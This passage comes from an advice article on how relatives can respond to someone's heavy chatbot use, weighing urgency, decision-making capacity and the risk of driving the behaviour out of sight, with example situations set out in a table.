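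A mother could tell her daughter, "Phones charge in the kitchen from ten, mine too. You're falling asleep in class. Let's see how it's going at half-term." The daughter has no say in whether there is a rule, but she knows the reason for it and when she can argue about it. Her mother can add that she won't take the phone away if her daughter tells her about something frightening the chatbot wrote. This gives the daughter less to fear from telling her, without weakening the limit. The mother shouldn't promise to keep everything secret, because she would have to break that promise if her daughter were in danger.

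If the chatbot was how her daughter calmed down at night, somebody has to be available at that hour for the first few weeks.

### A rule for deciding

Relatives should first judge how urgent the situation is. If serious harm could happen before a slower approach has time to work, they should act at once and accept that the person may be furious or hide things later.

If there is time, the next question is whether the person has the *capacity* to decide, meaning they can understand the choice and weigh its consequences. The Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction defines involuntary treatment as requiring both a lack of capacity and a risk of harm. Heavy chatbot use doesn't establish either. A man who gives up football for a chatbot may be making a bad decision, but he still has the capacity to make it. His relatives can tell him what worries them and decide what they will put up with.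 For a child, or an adult who lacks capacity, whoever is legally responsible may have to set the limit.

Finally, the family should work out what they would stop hearing about if the person began hiding things. The Canadian brief warns that fear of compulsory treatment may keep people from seeking help. A family that relies on what the person tells them to know whether he is safe should use the mildest pressure that will deal with the harm.

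| Situation | Time available | Capacity to decide | Cost of driving it out of sight | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend says she will kill herself tonight | Hours at most | Doubtful, with no time to find out | Small beside the danger | Stay with her and call emergency services, even if she objects |
| A man with a secret formula has hardly slept for three days | A day or so | Probably impaired | High, because his sister may be the only person he still talks to | Use LEAP to get him to a doctor that day, and call emergency services if he becomes a danger to himself or others |
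| A thirteen-year-old chats until two on school nights | Weeks | Limited, so her parents decide | High if the chatbot is where she takes her worst nights | Set a fixed rule, give the reason, and make it safe for her to report trouble |
| The clerk talks to his companion for four hours a night | Months | Intact | Moderate, since his sister can still see whether he gets to work | Carry on with dinners and agreed limits, and let his manager enforce the start time |

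Patience could most easily turn into doing nothing in the clerk's case. His sister should put a date in her diary, perhaps three months away, and write down now what she hopes will have changed by then. If he is about to lose his job when the date comes, she can't wait months more and should go through the questions again.
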